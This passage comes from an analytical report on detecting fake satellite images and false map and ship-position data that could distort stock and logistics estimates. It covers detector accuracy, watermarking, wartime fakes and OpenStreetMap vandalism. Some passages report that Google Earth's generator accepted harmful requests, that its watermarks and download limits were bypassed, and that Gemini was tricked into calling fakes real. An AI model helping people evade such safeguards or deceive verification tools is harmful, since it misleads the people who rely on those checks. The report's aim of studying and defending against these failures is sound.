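The researchers didn't test Yerzhanuly's transformer, and they trained on his two sources separately instead of together. Still, a 95% score on those sources seems weak evidence of how well a detector will do on others. GDD was the most useful training set despite having about 2% as many images as RSFAKE-1M, probably because its images came from more satellites and generators.

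DINOv3-sup, the simplest of the five detectors, adds one trained layer to a large general-purpose image network. After training on GDD, it correctly classified 99% of both real and fake images from familiar sources, but it caught only 72% of fakes from generators it had not seen. It recognised 97% of genuine images from familiar sources and 93% from new ones.

The 72% is an average of very different results. DINOv3-sup caught 97% of fakes from Stable Diffusion 3.5, a general image generator whose satellite pictures tend to look oddly symmetrical. It caught only 30% of those from RSPaint, which redraws part of a real satellite image as requested. The other four detectors caught 47% to 58% of RSPaint's images. Someone who wants to change an inventory figure would more plausibly alter a picture of the actual site than invent a whole landscape, so the RSPaint results are probably more relevant.

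The detectors also wrongly flagged genuine images. In one collection that was new to them, DINOv3-sup flagged 12% and Co-SPY 82%. The hardest images were cloudy, low in contrast or nearly featureless. Increasing the contrast reduced AIDE's false alarms in that collection from 100 to 81, but raised DINOv3-sup's from 40 to 44. A stock service that starts buying from a new satellite operator would need to retest its detector on that operator's genuine images.

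### Edits to part of an image

Most of the fakes in these tests were entirely synthetic images. *Towards a Better Characterization of Adversarial Attacks in Geospatial Imagery* (Zaveri and Maiya, June 2026) covers a wider range of tampering. Zaveri and Maiya, at the Institute for Defense Analyses in the US, tested whether 20 models could tell authentic images from three kinds of manipulation: content from generative models, subtle changes to pixel values, and patches designed to mislead a model. Some of the models were trained on satellite images, and some handle both images and text.

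The models generally detected generated content and patches most easily. They had the most trouble telling images with subtle pixel changes from authentic ones. F-Secure's car-park scenario included faint distortions of this kind. This finding doesn't apply directly to a lengthened tank shadow, which changes a few pixels a lot instead of many pixels slightly. Results also weakened on unseen variants of the manipulations and on images from outside collections, as they did with GDD.

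To test whether software can find a local edit, researchers need images with a mask, a record of exactly which pixels changed. *Towards a Satellite Image Manipulation and Deepfake Localization Benchmark Dataset* (Arndt, Varshney and colleagues, 2026), also from Oak Ridge, describes a prototype of such a collection, released in August. It has 30 authentic images and 30 altered ones, each with a mask. Ten of the altered images contain a random square pasted from another picture, ten contain a pasted object such as a car or a building, and ten contain an area redrawn by RSPaint.

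The researchers placed the objects and redrawn areas by hand, in sensible positions and at the right scale. They recorded when and how the satellites took the pictures, so a tester could check, for example, whether a slanted view makes edits harder to find. They recommend the set for evaluation, not training.

A test on 60 images can reveal a serious failure, such as a detector that misses every redrawn area, but it can't establish much more. If a detector catches 27 of the 30 altered images, its true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from 73% to 98%. If it catches 9 of 10 images with one type of edit, its true rate for that type could be as low as 56%. A detector with no false alarms on the 30 authentic images could still have a false-positive rate of almost 10%.

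The edits are also larger than a fraudster might need. The smallest pasted squares are 16 pixels wide, but in the earlier example, changing a strip of shadow five pixels long was enough to lower a tank's reading from 60% full to 40%.

GDD, the larger successor to this prototype, has 2,410 locally altered images. TruFor, a program built to locate edits in ordinary photographs, scored 0.62 on these images (pixel-level F1, where the maximum is 1) and 0.80 after training on GDD. When trained instead on FLDCF, an older collection, it scored 0.95 on FLDCF but only 0.27 on GDD.

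Objects copied from elsewhere in the same image remained among the hardest edits to find, probably because the copied pixels share the same sensor, moment, sun angle and processing, and no generator has altered them. A forger could, for example, paste a full tank over a half-empty one in the same tank farm. Neither Oak Ridge collection was built to test that case or to measure how an edit changes a stock estimate.

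### One fake in a thousand

Fakes make up about half, or at least a large share, of the images in the test sets above, but they would probably be very rare in a working archive. Suppose 100 of an archive's 100,000 images are fake and a detector is right 95% of the time on both fake and genuine images. It flags 95 of the fakes, but also 5% of the 99,900 genuine images, or 4,995. Fewer than 2% of its 5,090 alerts are correct, and an analyst who spent ten minutes on each would need about 21 working weeks to check them all.

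The same calculation with GDD's results shows how much worse detectors perform on unfamiliar images. The detectors in the table were all trained on GDD, and "new" means new generators and new sources of genuine images.

| Detector and images | Fakes found, out of 100 | False alarms | Share of alerts that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% accurate on both kinds | 95 | 4,995 | 1.9% |
| AIDE, familiar | 99 | 999 | 9.0% |
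| AIDE, new | 79 | 17,982 | 0.4% |
| DINOv3-sup, new | 72 | 6,993 | 1.0% |
| Co-SPY, new | 83 | 45,954 | 0.2% |

A stricter threshold would reduce the false alarms but miss more fakes. For half of its alerts to be right while it still caught 72 fakes, the detector could flag only 72 genuine images, or about one in 1,400. Confirming a rate that low would take thousands of genuine test images.

A second check helps a great deal if it is independent, meaning that it errs on different images. The arithmetic is easiest with odds:

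odds after an alert = odds before × (share of fakes flagged ÷ share of genuine images flagged)

The odds that a random image from this archive is fake are 1 to 999. An alert from the 95% detector multiplies them by 19 (0.95 ÷ 0.05), giving 19 to 999. A second independent alert multiplies them by 19 again, giving 361 to 999, or a 27% chance that the image is fake. But the second check also wrongly clears about five of the fakes the first one found.

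| Procedure | Fakes found | False alarms | Share of alerts that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| One detector | 95 | 4,995 | 1.9% |
| A second, independent detector checks the alerts | 90 | 250 | 27% |
| The second detector repeats half of the first one's false alarms | 90 | about 2,500 | 3.5% |
| A 99% accurate, independent comparison with another satellite's image | 94 | 50 | 65% |

Two detectors are unlikely to be fully independent. In the GDD tests, several wrongly flagged the same low-contrast images, and all five were poor at detecting images made with RSPaint. A picture of the same site from another operator is a better second check, because a forger would have to alter both. Chen and colleagues considered this far too slow for routine verification, but a service could limit it to alerts. The two pictures would need to be taken close together in time, since a tank can fill or empty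 within days in normal use.

An alert is much more likely to be correct when there are already grounds for suspicion. If an auditor thinks there is a 10% chance that a client has doctored a particular image, an alert from the same 95% detector raises that chance to 68%.

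## Case reports of fake satellite images in circulation

Fact-checkers usually start with a picture that already looks doubtful, so they are more likely to find a fake than someone screening a whole archive. They rely more on comparing the picture with genuine images of the same place than on automatic detectors. They have had many pictures to check because of the war between Iran and the United States and Israel, which began in early 2026.

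### A radar in the wrong country

Early in the war, the Tehran Times, an English-language newspaper linked to the Iranian state, posted two satellite images on X that it said showed an American radar in Qatar before and after an Iranian drone destroyed it. The post drew more than 950,000 views, according to DW's *Fact check* (2026).

Summers (2026), in *Fake footage of US-Iran war floods social media*, reported that the stated location was wrong and identified the site as the US Fifth Fleet's base in Manama, Bahrain. The German broadcaster DW matched the "before" picture to a Google Earth image from 10 February 2025, with every vehicle in the same position.

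The vehicles were another sign that the "after" picture was fake. Researchers told Chopra, for *Fake AI satellite imagery spurs US-Iran war disinformation*, that a row of cars stood in the same places in the genuine image and the altered one. Cars are very unlikely to stay in place for more than a year and then remain undisturbed through a strike, so someone almost certainly made the second picture from the first.

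Some buildings also changed shape between the two pictures, and Summers found extra ones at the top and bottom of the second. New construction can't explain the extra buildings, because the cars were in the same positions in both pictures. Google's detection tool also found SynthID, an invisible watermark that Google's image generators add, and reported that Google AI had made "all or part" of the picture.

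Iran did hit the Bahrain base. Genuine images from the satellite operators Planet Labs and Airbus showed damage there, but the details differed from those in the fake. Confirming that the strike happened was therefore not enough to authenticate the picture.

### Burning oil tanks and a base that matched nothing

An X account posing as MizarVision, a Shanghai company that analyses satellite images, posted a fake black-and-white image of smoke rising from the Ras Laffan refinery in Qatar. DW found the same layout of oil tanks on Google Earth, so the base picture was real. But all the explosions were at nearly the same stage, which suggested that someone had copied one plume several times.

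The sender's identity was also false. MizarVision publishes only on the Chinese platforms Weibo and WeChat, and it had warned in February that accounts using its name on X were impostors. A data buyer could check the sender's identity before examining the image.

On 8 and 9 April, people shared an aerial picture of burning buildings in a desert, captioned as a US base in Kuwait. Full Fact's *Fake photo of damaged US base in Kuwait shared online* compares it with genuine images of Ali Al Salem Air Base, which Iran had attacked days earlier. The real base is far larger than the one pictured. The fact-checkers also checked three other bases and the port of Shuaiba, but found no matching group of buildings.

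They then found a SynthID watermark. The watermark couldn't show whether AI had generated the whole scene or edited a real photograph, but the unfamiliar layout suggested that it had generated the whole scene.

Matching a suspect image to its source is stronger evidence than failing to find a match. The Bahrain match showed which image the forger had started from, whereas the Kuwait result depended on checking every plausible site. A stock service can check images more easily because it has coordinates for each tank farm and usually an earlier picture. It should easily notice an invented site, but an old picture of the right site with a few changed shadows would be much harder to detect.

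### How a generator's watermark works

SynthID adds its own signal to generated images instead of looking for the faults that generators leave behind. *SynthID-Image* (Gowal, Bunel and colleagues, 2025) describes two neural networks that Google DeepMind trains for this purpose. The encoder slightly changes an image's pixels after a generator has finished it, and the decoder later scores an image for signs of those changes.

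During training, the images also go through ordinary edits such as cropping and compression, so that the decoder learns to find the mark afterwards. In simplified notation:

choose *f* and *g* to minimise the average of: error(*g*(*τ*(*f*(*x*))), "marked") + error(*g*(*τ*(*x*)), "unmarked")

subject to *d*(*x*, *f*(*x*)) ≤ *ε*

Here *x* is an image, *f* the encoder, *g* the decoder and *τ* a random edit. The first term penalises missed marks and the second penalises false alarms. The last line limits the visible difference *d* between the original and the marked copy. A larger *ε* allows a sturdier mark but makes people more likely to see it.

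Gowal and colleagues tested a version that Google offers to partners on 10,000 everyday photographs and 30 kinds of edit. With the threshold set for 0.1% false positives, the decoder found 99.98% of the marks. When they combined several edits, each at its harshest setting, it found 98%. They didn't test satellite images, and they note that pictures with little structure are harder to mark invisibly. Images of open water and desert may therefore be difficult to mark. They also think no mark can be perfectly secure against deliberate removal or forgery.

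A missing mark can have several causes:

- The forger used a generator that doesn't add one, or pasted in the damage by hand.
- The edit was too small. Google's *Verify AI-generated images, videos, and audio* warns that minor alterations may not carry a detectable mark, and a tank shadow lengthened by five pixels could well fall into that group.
- Repeated editing destroyed the mark.
- The checker used the wrong tool. Gemini, Google's chatbot, recognises only marks from Google's own generators, although other companies now use SynthID.

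According to the same help page, a missing watermark means Google AI didn't make or edit the image. That claim is too strong, given the page's own warning about repeated alterations. OpenAI, which adopted SynthID for its images in May, is more careful. *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) says the company's checking tool gives no definite conclusion when it finds no signal.

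Detecting a mark is much stronger evidence than failing to detect one, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose 100 of 1,000 doubtful images are fake, and the decoder finds a mark in 40 of the fakes. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, it also flags about one of the 900 genuine images. A flagged image is then about 98% likely to be fake. For an unflagged image, the chance of being fake falls only from 10% to 6.3%.

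Even a correct detection shows only that someone used Google's AI on the file. They may have used it to sharpen a genuine photograph, which would then carry the mark even though the scene is real.

The software around the decoder can fail too. Schenk (2026), in *Warning*, found that Gemini repeated its result for the first file in a chat when checking later files. If a user uploaded a real photograph and then a generated one, it reported no watermark in either. When the order was reversed, it reported a watermark in both. Google told Schenk on 16 July that it had fixed the fault. Before the fix, an auditor who checked a batch of site images in one conversation would have received a result based on the image itself only for the first.

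### When genuine images are hard to get

Commercial operators restricted their images during the war. The Decoder's *AI-generated war footage is going viral while real satellite imagery disappears* reports that Planet Labs lengthened its delay on high-resolution images from four days to two weeks. The delay covered Iran, allied bases and the Gulf states. Vantor, formerly Maxar, blocked images of US and allied bases.

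Both companies said they weren't acting on government orders. But the Federation of American Scientists' *Google Introduces Deepfake Satellite Imagery* (2026) states that Planet blocked its Middle East images that spring at the Trump administration's request. The accounts may refer to different steps, or Planet could have agreed to a request without being ordered to.

A delay matters most when a checker needs a new image to see what has happened since the last one. It matters less when a fake was built on an old image, because that old image can expose it. The table shows how a two-week delay would have affected each check if it had applied at that place and time.

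| What the checker wanted to know | Genuine image needed | Effect of a two-week delay |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the "after" picture of the Bahrain base was altered | The February 2025 original | None |
| What damage the Bahrain base had really suffered | One taken after the strike | Up to two weeks' wait |
| Whether the Ras Laffan plumes covered an existing picture | An older view of the tanks | None |
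| Whether the Kuwait picture showed a known base | Existing views of the bases | None |
| Whether the terminal at Niamey airport in Niger was on fire | One taken during or after the attack | Up to two weeks' wait |

In the Niamey case, Vantor told Chopra that its own images had helped show that pictures of the burning terminal were fake.

Checking a stock figure almost always requires a new image. An auditor working on year-end accounts can usually wait two weeks for one from a second operator, but a trader can't. If an operator blocks the images altogether, the auditor too has to find another source.

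The comparison image can itself be false. The Federation of American Scientists, a US research group, reports that a Dutch company sold it a doctored image of Volkel Air Base in the Netherlands. Ordering images directly, as PwC's auditors did, does not protect against a supplier that alters sensitive sites. Map services often blur such sites or crudely paint over them, which makes the change easy to see. The federation worries that generative AI could replace the blur with a convincing landscape.

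### Google Earth's short-lived image generator

On 30 July 2026, Google added an image generator to Google Earth, which had been used as the reference to expose the Bahrain fake. A user could zoom in on a place, press "create image" and describe a change. Google's image model, Nano Banana 2, then redrew the view. Horowitz (2026), in *Transform any place with Nano Banana in Google Earth*, suggested using the generator to picture ancient Pompeii or plan a shopping district.

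Journalists and researchers quickly tried requests with more potential for harm. Brumfiel (2026), in *Google pauses AI satellite images, after fears of deepfakes in the sky*, reports that the US broadcaster NPR easily produced an image of fires on Kharg Island, the site of a major Iranian oil terminal. The Dutch researcher Henk van Ess added a nuclear plant to an image of Iran and a bomb crater to one of a hospital in Gaza, and the tool refused none of his requests. AFP generated an image of a suspicious warehouse full of vans in the US state of Georgia.

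Jake Godin of Bellingcat, a group that investigates using public data, pointed out that forgers could already make fake satellite images, but that a single tool would speed up the work and put more fakes into circulation. Van Ess argued that a fake made in Google Earth "inherits the credibility of the map it was born on". He also expected officials to dismiss genuine photographs of atrocities as AI, which they could do without using the tool. The Federation of American Scientists shared these concerns, but thought such images were unlikely to start wars or influence military targeting on their own.

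Google at first defended the feature, saying that it blocked harmful topics and that anyone unsure about an image could check for SynthID. On 31 July it withdrew the feature. Engadget's *Google rolls back the needless AI generation tools* (2026) quotes Google's statement that people "uniquely trust Google Earth for a reliable view of the world". Google said that professionals had found good uses for the tool, but that screenshots of some generated images appeared to break its rules, and that it would work on "stronger guardrails". It also said that the generated images had never appeared in the main Google Earth view for other users. Hong (2026), in *Google quietly discontinues its Earth AI feature a day after its rollout*, asked whether the feature would return and got no immediate answer.

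The existing safeguards were easy to get around. Google's *Generate images with Nano Banana (Experimental)* told users that they couldn't download the images and that each one carried a visible watermark as well as the invisible one. A screenshot bypassed the download restriction, and Tech Brew's *Google Earth, now with a side of potentially harmful fantasy* notes that the visible watermark was easy to crop out.

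The invisible SynthID mark also seems to have failed at times. BOOM's *Can we trust Google Earth as evidence anymore?* reports that van Ess ran his fakes through a Google checking tool, which found no SynthID, and that the BBC's verification team tricked Gemini into calling its own fakes real. These were informal trials on a few pictures, so they can't establish a failure rate. They may also have been harder than the laboratory test. According to a user note on X quoted by The National (2026), the mark covered only the generated parts of an image, which made up less than a quarter of it in the examples tested. If so, a cropped screenshot could consist mostly of unmarked pixels.

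### From human readers to counting systems

All these wartime fakes were aimed at people, and none of the reports describes one entering an automated system that counts stock or plans deliveries. That is weak evidence that it hasn't happened, because fact-checkers monitor social media rather than companies' image archives, and a company that found a fake in its archive might not disclose it.

Case reports can't show how common fakes are either, since a fake becomes a case only when somebody checks it. The New York Times identified more than 110 AI-made pictures and videos of the war in two weeks, but nobody knows how many it missed. Careless forgeries are probably overrepresented among the known cases. If the forger of the Bahrain picture had moved the cars, the fake would have been harder to expose.

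A fake image can affect trade even if no software misreads it. In 2023, according to AFP, an AI image of an explosion at the Pentagon briefly unsettled financial markets. A trader who believed the Ras Laffan picture could likewise have bought oil even if every model used to read tank levels worked correctly.

If a stock service processed a picture like that one, the age of the original photograph might cause a larger error than the smoke. The model could still find the tanks between the plumes, but it would measure their shadows as they were when the satellite took the photograph. The service would then report old stock levels under a new date.

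Such a picture could arrive through a trusted supplier. The Decoder describes how Der Spiegel and other German news organisations received ground-level war pictures that were probably AI-made. The pictures came from the agency SalamPix and reached German picture databases through the French agency Abaca Press. An Iranian photographer admitted passing on images from a Revolutionary Guards platform without labelling them. A stock service that buys through resellers faces a similar risk unless it can trace each image to the satellite operator.

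## Records of false edits in open maps

Map edits are easier to trace than images that pass through resellers. OpenStreetMap publishes every version of every road and building, with the time of each change and the account that made it. Researchers can therefore study false edits that people actually made instead of planting their own.

The map consists of points, lines that join points, and groups of both. Short labels called tags describe each one, for example as a main road with a certain speed limit. Contributors submit batches of edits called changesets, which go live immediately without approval.

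Errors in OpenStreetMap can spread widely. Big Muddy Blog (2026) lists Amazon, Apple, Microsoft, Uber and the map supplier Mapbox among the organisations that use its data. Logistics companies can also get the data through Overture Maps, a joint project that combines open map data from many sources. Overture Maps (2024) names logistics among the uses of its road data, and Microsoft, Meta and TomTom as early adopters. Overture Maps' *2026-05-20 release notes* (2026) attribute 94 million kilometres of its transport data to OpenStreetMap.

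### Wrong turns and wrong labels

The direction of a one-way street in OpenStreetMap normally follows the order of its points, so someone can reverse the street without changing its shape or name. Suppose lorries leave a depot by a one-way street 400 m long. If an edit reverses the street, routing software might send them round a 3 km loop instead. At 30 km/h, that adds about five minutes to each trip, or five hours a day for a depot with 60 departures. The software would also route returning drivers the wrong way down the street.

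An invented road makes journeys look too short. If a false shortcut cuts a 12 km route to 8 km, the predicted time at 40 km/h falls from 18 minutes to 12. A model that learns arrival times from past journeys might partly correct this, because drivers would still take 18 minutes. But it could do so by learning that roads in the area are slow, which would make its predictions for other trips too long. A false map edit changes which roads appear on the map, unlike false journey reports such as those in the traffic experiments described earlier, which distort the recorded speeds on real roads.

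Map errors can also get into image models. Developers often lay map outlines over satellite images to get training labels cheaply, so a storage tank drawn on an empty field becomes a picture of bare ground labelled "tank". The errors can then return to the map, because other projects use image models to update it. *ML Updates for OpenStreetMap* (2024) surveys this work. A few false tanks would probably do little harm to a large training set, since most laboratory attacks on overhead images needed a lot of poisoned data. They could do more harm in the list a service uses to choose which sites to count.

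### The 2012 and 2018 incidents

In January 2012, OpenStreetMap reported that users on Google's network in India had been deleting and moving map data. According to UPI (2012), their changes included "subtle edits like reversing one-way streets." Two accounts had changed the map in London, New York and elsewhere. Google said the accounts belonged to contractors who had acted on their own behalf and no longer worked on its projects.

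The scale of the damage is unclear. Firstpost (2012) reports 102,000 "hits" from at least 17 accounts over a year, but a hit is a visit to the site, not necessarily an edit. The Register's *Google accused of vandalising OpenStreetMap* (2012) reports that an OpenStreetMap administrator who claimed to have found the problem dismissed the affair as a "mountain out of tiny pimples".

A better-documented case began on 10 August 2018, when a contributor to OpenStreetMap replaced New York City's name with an antisemitic slur. OpenStreetMap's *OSM condemns recent anti-semitic vandalism* (2018) says that volunteers fixed the name within two hours and blocked the account. Yet *Hack causes major apps to show anti-Semitic name* (Villarreal, 2018) reports that the slur appeared on 30 August in Snapchat, Citi Bike and Foursquare. All three used maps from Mapbox.

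Mapbox's software flagged an anti-Semitic edit on 16 August, but a human reviewer then approved it by mistake (The Map Room, *Anti-Semitic Map Vandalism Strikes Mapbox*, 2018). According to Gundersen's *Zero tolerance for hate speech*, Mapbox's own account, the review tool marked the edit as a significant change to a major feature but didn't treat the wording as an additional risk. Users were exposed to the slur for four hours. Mapbox fixed it 57 minutes after a customer complained, and admitted that its design had let one person become a single point of failure.

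By the date of the alert, OpenStreetMap had shown the correct name for six days. If the review tool had compared the flagged edit with the current map, it could have rejected the slur without anyone judging the wording. The same comparison would work for a reversed street if somebody had already corrected it.

### The 2024 attacks and limits on new accounts

In 2024, vandals attacked the map repeatedly. After an attack in April, offensive street names stayed visible even where volunteers had repaired the data, because browsers and servers had stored images of the damaged map.

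In *Praise of the Data Working Group* (2024), the OpenStreetMap Foundation's board published a timeline of a June attack on the map. The group's volunteers deal with vandalism and disputes. The attackers registered at least 24 accounts on the evening of 12 June. The next morning they uploaded 17,763 altered versions of map objects in about an hour, and 19,779 within 99 minutes. Other volunteers rushed to undo the damage, but often restored an earlier vandalised version. Stopping these repairs and cleaning the database took a further three hours and 14 minutes. *Have you spotted vandalism on openstreetmap.org?* therefore asks people to report such damage instead of fixing a few streets themselves.

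OpenStreetMap had already limited how fast new accounts could edit. *Analyzing the Changesets of OSM Newcomers*, from the Heidelberg research institute HeiGIT, describes a limit of 1,000 edits an hour on an account's first day, enough for about 200 simple buildings. The June attackers averaged about 740 uploads per account in the first hour, so a limit of this size could not have stopped them if they had spread the uploads evenly across accounts. Administrators responded by also limiting the area a new account could edit.

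HeiGIT tested the speed limit on data from January to October 2023. It would have affected 3,304 of 132,423 new contributors, but the working group had blocked only 294 of the 3,304 for vandalism. More than half of those affected were mapping for humanitarian projects. The limit looks better when measured by changesets, since 134 accounts that were later deleted had made 39,978 of the 58,193 affected changesets. Some of those accounts may have belonged to vandals, but the list of deleted accounts does not record why they were deleted.

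A rate limit on edits can itself damage the map. In August 2025, Woazboat described in *Add the ability to rate limit edits* how a returning contributor's upload from a new account hit the limit and left buildings scrambled, presumably because the server accepted only some of the moved points.

Checking the content of each upload is harder. In *Cyber attacks in the OSM space*, a 2024 community discussion, one participant said that a check that read only the uploaded data could catch a slur but could not identify what had changed. Detecting a reversed street would also require the previous version. Flagging the new direction as possibly wrong would require loading the connecting streets, which the participant thought would probably be too slow.

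### Rules that flag suspicious edits

Most checking happens after an edit goes live. A widely used tool, OSMCha, applies a set of rules to each changeset and flags it for review. Some rules concern its size, such as more than 1,000 deletions. Others look for implausible shapes or tags, such as roads that cross without joining. A third kind concerns the contributor, who may have made fewer than five edits or been blocked several times. OSMCha also looks for words such as "google" and "pokemon" in the contributor's comments. (Players of the game Pokémon Go have added false features to the map to gain an advantage.)

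*Spatiotemporal Analysis of OpenStreetMap Editing Activities in Japan Using the OSMCha*, presented by Seto in 2026, covers all 740,038 changesets made in Japan from 2022 to 2025. OSMCha flagged 34% of them, or about 174 a day. The most common reason was that the contributor was new, which made up about a quarter of all reasons recorded.

The share of flagged changesets fell over the period, but Seto attributes this mainly to changes in the rules.

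| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of changesets flagged | 40.7% | 30.8% | 28.8% |
| Flags for invalid changes to tags | 11,148 | 863 | 0 |
| Flags for changing the shape of a motorway or trunk road | 10,836 | 482 | 0 |
| Flags for contributors with several blocks | 177 | 3,069 | 3,710 |

The third row is the most worrying for a logistics company because lorries depend on motorways and trunk roads, and the rule that checked their shape had stopped producing flags by 2025. Other rules may still catch some of these edits, but a company that relies on OSMCha should check which rules are active.

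Seto does not report how often the flags were right, and leaves for future work the edits that reviewers marked as harmful. Mapbox's *Validating every change* (2018) put vandalism at 0.2% of changesets worldwide. As a rough estimate, at that rate Japan would have had about 1,480 vandalised changesets in four years. Even if OSMCha had flagged every one, they would make up only about 0.6% of its roughly 254,500 flagged changesets. This low share isn't entirely a fault, because some flags serve other purposes, such as the thousands each year that mark a contributor's request for review.

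How often OSMCha flags a changeset also depends heavily on how people edit. It flagged 4% of changesets from StreetComplete, a phone app for recording small details on the spot, and 41% from iD, the main web editor. It flagged 96.5% of changesets from one account that seems to exist only for bulk imports.

### A classifier trained on reverted edits

Instead of using fixed rules, a classifier can learn from past vandalism. Tempelmeier and Demidova (2022), in *Attention-Based Vandalism Detection in OpenStreetMap*, present one called OVID, which uses three groups of features:

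- For the changeset: its size and area, the editing software, the length of the comment, and whether the contributor used aerial images.
- For the contributor: the age of the account, the number of active weeks, and past edits.
- For each edit: the type of object, its number of versions and previous authors, its tags, and whether its name changed.

A changeset may contain one bad edit among several good ones, so OVID learns how much weight to give each. It scores every edit for relevance and turns the scores into weights:

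weight of an edit = exp(its score) ÷ sum of exp(score) over all the edits

With scores of 2, 0 and 0, the first edit gets 79% of the weight and the others about 11% each. The full model does this several times in parallel to detect different signs of vandalism. If a changeset has more edits than a set maximum (the researchers tried 10, 20 and 30), OVID leaves out the individual edits and uses only the other two groups.

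To build their main dataset, the researchers searched for corrective changesets from 2014 to 2019 whose comments mentioned "vandalism" and traced the edits these had undone. They then added an equal number of randomly chosen normal changesets, for a total of 18,276 examples. They also tested OVID on 2,018 changesets, half of them vandalism that the community had identified by hand. In the table, precision is the share of alerts that were right, and recall is the share of vandalism found.

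| Detector | Main dataset: precision | Recall | Hand-identified set: precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OVID | 80.4% | 83.0% | 69.9% | 70.8% |
| OVID without contributor features | 67.5% | 86.2% | 53.8% | 62.7% |
| OSMPatrol, an older rule-based system | 53.9% | 96.3% | 52.2% | 91.8% |

OSMPatrol found most of the vandalism only because it flagged nearly everything. OVID is clearly better, but its precision depends on information about who made the edit, so it would be weaker against false edits from an established account.

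OVID also seems poorly suited to finding reversed streets, because none of its listed features records a street's direction or the shape of a road. If someone reverses a street by changing the order of its points, the name and tags stay the same, and the features record only that someone modified a line.

Half of the test examples were vandalism, which is far from normal. Mapbox counted about 30,000 changesets a day in 2018, of which 0.2%, or 60, would be vandalism. If OVID's error rates on the main dataset held, a day's alerts would look like this:

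| Setting | Vandalism found, out of 60 | Good changesets flagged | Share of alerts that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 50 | about 6,080 | 0.8% |
| Strict (97% precision in the test) | 12 | about 185 | 6% |

Tempelmeier and Demidova suggest that a strict setting could block changesets automatically. At these rates, it would block about 15 good changesets for every bad one, so people would still need to review the alerts.

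The training labels miss some false edits, and a better model can't fix that. A false edit enters the dataset only if somebody noticed it, undid it and called it vandalism. When the correction's comment didn't identify the changeset that made the false edit, the researchers kept only cases where the correction deleted an object that a single person had edited. That rule can capture an invented road, but not a real street whose direction one person reversed and another restored.

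Unnoticed false edits can end up among the normal examples. The researchers consider their number negligible, which is reasonable when measuring overall accuracy but not when measuring how well a detector finds subtle tampering. Suppose vandals make 100 false edits and volunteers correct 60. If a detector finds 50 of those 60 but only five of the other 40, a test based on corrections would give a recall of 83%, while the true figure would be 55%.

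### Vandals and beginners

Detectors that treat new accounts as suspicious will flag many honest people. OpenStreetMap does not count simple mistakes as vandalism, but a beginner who accidentally deletes a road does the same damage as a vandal. Mapbox found that 30% of new contributors made a mistake in their first ten edits, and that low-quality changesets were ten times as common as vandalism.

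In *Detecting vandalism in OpenStreetMap*, Neis (2017) reviewed roughly 1,200 suspicious changesets in early 2017 and questioned the contributors of 283 of them. He judged 45% of these to be related to vandalism, or about a tenth of all the changesets he reviewed. Only 20 contributors replied, and some had not realised that their changes would go into the live map.

One case shows how much local knowledge a reviewer may need. In 2021, Facebook described how it cleaned its copy of the map, and cited the road name "Pikachu Pass" as a Pokémon-related name it had removed. A local volunteer objected that the name might be real and drove out to ask the landowner. The road did not exist. A student had mapped it, perhaps because an old strip for turning tractors was still faintly visible in aerial images. Facebook had removed the name, which was the most obvious clue, but left the false road in place.

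For routing, whether a mapped road exists matters more than the editor's intention. Intention becomes more important when deciding how to respond to the edit, because a vandal may return with new accounts, while a beginner mostly needs advice.

Few people do this work at OpenStreetMap itself. The OpenStreetMap Foundation's *DWG Activity Report Q4 2023* lists 11 active members in the Data Working Group and 818 reports received that quarter, with a median time to first reply of nine hours. Mapbox had a larger team, which reviewed about 80,000 changes a day in 2018, but the New York label still got through that year.

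### Delayed and filtered copies

Companies can protect themselves by using a checked copy of the map, such as Daylight, which Facebook released to the public. In the account that mentions Pikachu Pass, Facebook reported fixing more than 360 examples of vandalism, 16 obscene names, and over 122,000 features with other faults, such as roads that crossed rivers without a bridge.

Daylight also used a learned detector for false names. *Introducing OpenStreetMap user embeddings* (Li and Anderson, 2021) describes how it compares contributors by what they edit and when. A change is less suspicious if its author resembles the last five people who edited the same object. Adding this kind of information improved the AUROC by a relative 1.3%. The researchers took candidate examples from OSMCha, so the training data was unlikely to include vandalism that OSMCha's rules had missed.

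Overture used Daylight for part of its map in 2024 and has its own automated checks. Geo Week News' *Overture Maps Publishes Transportation Network Data Case Study* describes how TomTom removes inconsistencies from the road network before Overture publishes it. Such processing can also introduce errors. In September 2026, Overture had to replace a release because its software had given some features faulty identifiers.

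A delay between copying map data and releasing it does not by itself remove false edits. Overture's release of 20 May 2026 used OpenStreetMap data from 10 May, so a correction made on 11 May would have missed the release unless Overture added it separately. If a false edit lasts two hours, a company that copies the map once a day has about an 8% chance of picking it up and would then keep it for a day. Copying the map every 30 days lowers the chance to 0.3%, but the company would keep the error for 30 days, so the average exposure is two hours in both cases.

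Waiting to see whether an edit survives works better. In the 2024 discussion, a participant reported that the OpenStreetMap Foundation was seeking money for a second database containing only data that had stayed unchanged for a day, a week or a month. A one-week wait would have kept out both the New York slur and the June attack. It would also delay genuine road closures by a week and let through any false road that nobody noticed within that week.

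### Roads drawn with AI

Contributors increasingly use AI to trace roads from satellite images, accepting or correcting the lines it proposes. This makes the origin of map data harder to establish, though it isn't tampering. State of the Map Europe's *Transparency and Trust in Collaborative Mapping* (2025) notes that contributors have no consistent way of tagging roads traced this way.

In *Transparency and Trust in Collaborative Mapping*, Andorful, Herfort and colleagues (2025) tested whether machine-learning models could identify roads mapped with AI. AI tends to space the points along a road more evenly than people do, which may help identify these roads. The models worked best on roads that were purely human or purely machine-made, and did worse on AI-assisted roads that people had edited. Knowing when the edits were made helped, but the researchers expect such patterns to change over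 time.

If an earlier model mistook a dry stream for a road and a contributor accepted the suggestion, a new image model trained on the map would learn the same mistake from what looks like a human label. Comparing the new model's output with the map would then make the error look correct. Provenance records could help if they noted which tool had proposed each road. Without such records, a developer who wants independent labels would have to check a sample of roads against recent images or on the ground.

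## Ship positions checked against radar images

Unlike a road in OpenStreetMap, a ship's position report has no earlier versions. A checker has to compare it with what ships can physically do, the locations of the stations that received it, reports from other ships, or an image of the sea.

Trade estimates depend on ships' reported positions. A service that tracks oil flows infers a shipment when a tanker reports a stop at a terminal in one country and, weeks later, at a terminal in another. If the first stop is false, the service credits the oil to the wrong exporter or misses it altogether.

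The position that a ship broadcasts over AIS comes from its satellite-navigation receiver. A false position can arise in three ways:

- The crew falsifies it, while the ship's own navigation works normally.
- Outside interference corrupts satellite navigation. A transmitter on land or in the air sends counterfeit satellite signals, so receivers in range calculate a wrong position, or it drowns out the real signals, so they calculate none.
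- The data stream contains errors, such as two ships with the same identity number.

People call the first two "spoofing", which is confusing because the crew is responsible for one and a victim of the other.

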